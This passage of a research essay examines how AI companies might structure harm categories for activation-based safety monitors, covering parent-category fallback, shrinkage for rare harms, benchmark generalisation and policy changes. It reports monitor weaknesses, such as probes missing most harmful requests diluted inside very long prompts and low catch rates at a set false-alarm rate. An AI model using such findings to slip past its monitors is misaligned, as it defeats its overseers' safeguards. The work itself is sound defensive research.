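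The domains themselves form a flat list. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) to a weaker model. Within cybersecurity, Anthropic grades requests by risk. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists three grades that its probes monitored:

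- prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw
- dual uses, such as finding security flaws

These grades form a severity scale, and a company can set different thresholds on it for different users without changing the topics. Topic and severity together make a grid, which a tree of harm types would not capture.

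### Which benefits need a tree?

Most of the benefits that a tree might bring require something weaker:

| Benefit | What it requires | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap check before an expensive one | No geometry | Large savings in the systems above |
| Falling back to a broader category | No geometry to calculate, but groups to be useful | Only indirect evidence for harms |
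| Learning a rare harm from related ones | Groups | No published test on harm categories found |
| Doing either over several levels | A nested tree | No published test on harm categories found |

### Falling back to the parent category

A monitor that cannot decide between two narrow categories can still name the broad one. Suppose it gives a question about a home-made weapon these probabilities:

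| Category | Probability |
|---|---|
| Firearms | 0.48 |
| Explosives | 0.40 |
| Phishing | 0.06 |
| Identity theft | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 0.04 |

If the company requires a probability of at least 0.80 for the monitor to report a category, no narrow category qualifies. But weapons as a whole has 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, so the monitor reports "weapons". If the probabilities for explosives and phishing were swapped, weapons would have only 0.54 and fraud 0.42. The monitor would then move up one more level and report "harmful, type unknown", with a probability of 0.96.

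The calculation works for any written tree, whatever the geometry, but its usefulness depends on whether the monitor tends to confuse categories that share a parent. The MLCommons list would do badly because it groups firearms with fraud under nonviolent crimes rather than with high-yield explosives. Nonviolent crimes would have a probability of 0.56, so the monitor could report only that the request was harmful, even though it had almost narrowed the request down to weapons.

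Kakkar and colleagues' probes for harmful reasoning usually ranked the correct behaviour among their top five predictions. This is indirect evidence that falling back to a parent category could help, but fallback requires those predictions to share a parent, which the study did not check.

A company could also choose the parent categories by counting how often the monitor confuses each pair of categories on labelled prompts, then grouping the pairs it confuses most. These counts would guide the choice more directly than distances between category means, which ignore how widely the prompts in each category vary.

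### Borrowing from sibling categories

Rare harms are a harder problem. An average over ten prompts can be far from the true mean of its category. If the category has well-studied siblings, a monitor can move the estimate towards their shared parent, a method called shrinkage:

estimate = [*n* × *m*(child) + *k* × *m*(parent)] / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of examples of the child, and *k* sets how much weight the parent gets. The best choice is *k* = σ²/τ², where σ² is the average squared distance of single prompts from their category's mean and τ² is the average squared distance of the children's true means from the parent. The parent therefore gets more weight when prompts vary a lot within a category, or when the children's means are close together.

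For example, let σ² be 20 and *n* be 10. The raw average then has an expected squared error of 20/10 = 2. If the monitor gives the child's own examples a weight of *W* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), the error becomes

*W*² × 2 + (1 − *W*)² × (squared distance from the target to the child's true mean)

Four choices of target give these results:

| Shrink towards | Squared distance to the child's true mean | Weight on own examples | Expected squared error |
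|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 2.00 |
| The mean of all harms | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The correct parent | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A wrong parent, trusted as if it were correct | 5 | 0.33 | 2.44 |

The second row uses no groups, so even a star tree would give part of the benefit. The benefit in the third row depends on siblings being closer to each other than to other harms. A nested tree would add a step that moves the parent's mean towards the mean of a broader category. If the activations do not follow the written taxonomy, a category can have the wrong parent, and the last row shows that this makes the estimate worse than using the ten examples alone.

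Shrinkage helps a monitor distinguish a rare weapon from fraud or from harmless prompts, but not from other weapons. If two siblings have the same number of examples, shrinkage moves both means towards the parent by the same proportion. This shortens the line between the means without changing its direction, so it adds no information about how the siblings differ.

The benefit shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the third row, the child's own average gets 98% of the weight with 1,000 examples. Companies can generate training examples with language models, so they may have enough data for the benefit to be small. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples did not improve it.

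### Which boundaries survive a change of benchmark?

Shrinkage improves category means, so it is worthwhile only if means make good monitors. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared three ways of separating safe from unsafe prompts in nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The first measures whether a prompt is closer to the mean of the safe prompts or the mean of the unsafe ones. The second compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in each class, and the third uses a linear boundary trained on the labels. Each method reads the last token of the prompt at every layer and combines the results.

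The researchers first tested the methods on new prompts from the seven benchmarks used for training. They then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the one left out. The last column below averages the results for three hard benchmarks: BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. Scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Same benchmarks | Hard benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
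| Distance to class means | 0.883 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 |

The trained boundary is clearly better than the class means on familiar benchmarks and slightly worse on the hard new ones. Sim and Park also measured the gap between safe and unsafe prompts relative to the variation within each class. About 95% of this gap remained on the hard benchmarks with the class means, compared with only 31% with the trained boundary.

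The difference is smaller than that contrast suggests, because the trained boundary started with a much larger gap. On the new benchmarks, the gaps were 0.96 for the class means and 0.85 for the trained boundary. The advantage of class means also varied by benchmark. In a related comparison that simply combined the scores from all layers, class means scored 0.877 against 0.799 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, but 0.733 against 0.767 on BeaverTails.

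Neither method would be adequate alone. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the class means caught only 37.5% of the unsafe prompts in the hard benchmarks, and the trained boundary caught 33.8%. That false-alarm rate is also 50 times the rate in the three-design example.

Sim and Park used only safe and unsafe labels, so their results don't directly show whether harm and refusal categories form a tree. The results are still a reason to test monitors based on category means, particularly for harms expressed in unfamiliar wording. A fair test would compare shrunken means, raw means and a trained boundary on prompts from datasets not used to fit any of the three.

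### Harms that span branches

A cascade that follows only the most probable branch returns one category, even if a request involves several. In the data that Mo and colleagues relabelled, 35% of unsafe conversations had two or more labels, which means an average of at least 1.35 labels per unsafe conversation. A monitor that returned one correct label for each of these conversations would therefore find at most 74% of the labels.

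Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, built a system with this limitation. A router reads a model's response and sends it to one of six modules, each trained to rewrite responses with a particular harm:

- profanity
- sexual content
- social bias
- unethical behaviour
- violence
- harm in general

The modules are small sets of extra weights for the language model, not probes. The router always picks a single harm, which the researchers list as a limitation.

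The six categories form a flat list, so "harm" is a sibling of its own subtypes. A violent response could reasonably go to either the harm module or the module for its subtype. In a tree, general harm would be the parent, and the router would use it only when no narrower label was likely enough.

The router's F1 score was above 80% on three datasets, but this measures agreement with another language model, which supplied the correct answers. The evidence that specialised modules write better corrections is weaker, because the untrained versions of the same language models did about as well.

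Separate thresholds for each branch would handle overlapping harms better. A request to write phishing emails that sell illegal guns could then exceed both the weapons threshold and the fraud threshold. Separate thresholds would also cause more false alarms, for the same reason as with the 55 detectors. A tree-based monitor can use them, but it would then have to follow several branches at once, which loses some of the tree's simplicity.

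### New kinds of harm

A monitor with only narrow categories has no label for a new kind of harm. A tree could partly solve this by providing broader categories. If a request about an unfamiliar weapon lay near the weapons mean but far from firearms and explosives, the monitor could label it "weapons, other". This requires the narrow categories to form groups, and it works only if the new harm resembles a known one. Distillation is a difficult case because a request made to copy a model's abilities may look like an ordinary question about mathematics or programming.

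A general detector can sometimes catch harms outside its training data. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 prompts derived from sexually explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of harmless scenes at home. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored an AUROC of 0.88 on a benchmark that also covers violence, hate and self-harm, but only 0.75 on a mixed collection that included tweets and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The two test sets differ in both style and type of harm, so we cannot tell which difference caused the drop.

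Sometimes a harmful request is new to a monitor only in its format. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those inserted into very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The researchers largely solved this problem by using probes that score a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch of text. A better arrangement of harm categories would not have solved it.

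Adding a category also means retraining part of the system. Campbell and colleagues can train a new module without changing the others, but they have to retrain the router that chooses between modules. With a tree, a company might retrain only the classifier for the affected branch, if the new harm belongs to a single branch.

### When the policy changes

A company can revise its policy quickly, but doing so does not change the model's activations. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for security flaws, which its predecessor restricted, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic explains that attackers more often work from compiled programs, while defenders usually have the source code. This revision splits what many taxonomies would treat as one narrow category.

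If a monitor already distinguishes the two kinds of request, the company only has to change the action attached to one of them, which requires narrow labels but not a tree. If the monitor has a single category for finding flaws, the company needs new labelled examples and a new boundary, even if the old category fitted well into a tree.

Shrinkage could make the revised monitor worse. Suppose the means for source code and compiled programs lie at 0 and 3 on a line, with their parent at 1.5. The boundary should be halfway between them, at 1.5. If the company has only ten examples for source code and gives them a weight of one third, that mean moves from 0 to 1. The mean for compiled programs stays at 3 because it has plenty of examples. The boundary therefore moves to 2, and the monitor allows some requests about compiled programs that it should block.

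Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Users with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should see far fewer interruptions. The update changed the safeguards around the model, so it would not have changed the categories of a monitor that took them from the model's own geometry.

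### The case for training on labels

The simplest alternative is to ignore the geometry and train a classifier on examples of each category. The classifier can learn whatever distinctions the policy makes, if the activations contain the information needed. A company can retrain it when the policy changes and still use the written tree for reports and for fallback. The evidence on hyperbolic classifiers also supports this approach, since curved distances did not improve the detection of harmful prompts.

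With labels, a company can also choose how much each kind of mistake matters, which it could not learn from any measurement of distances between categories. Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The probe they chose wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

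The main argument against relying on labels alone is that trained boundaries can fit the quirks of their training data, as Sim and Park's results suggest. This problem is most serious for rare harms, where a company may have only a few examples from one or two writers. Geometry could help there. To measure how much, researchers could treat one harm as rare and train monitors on 10, 30 and 100 examples of it, using four versions of shrinkage: towards the mean of all harms, the parent in a written taxonomy, the parent found in the activations, and a randomly chosen parent. They would then test all four versions, along with a classifier trained only on labels, on prompts from new writers.

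If the parent found in the activations did no better than the mean of all harms, a star would be enough. If it did better than both the mean and the random parent, grouping related harms would be worthwhile. Only a further gain from adding a second level of parents would show that the monitor benefits from a nested tree.
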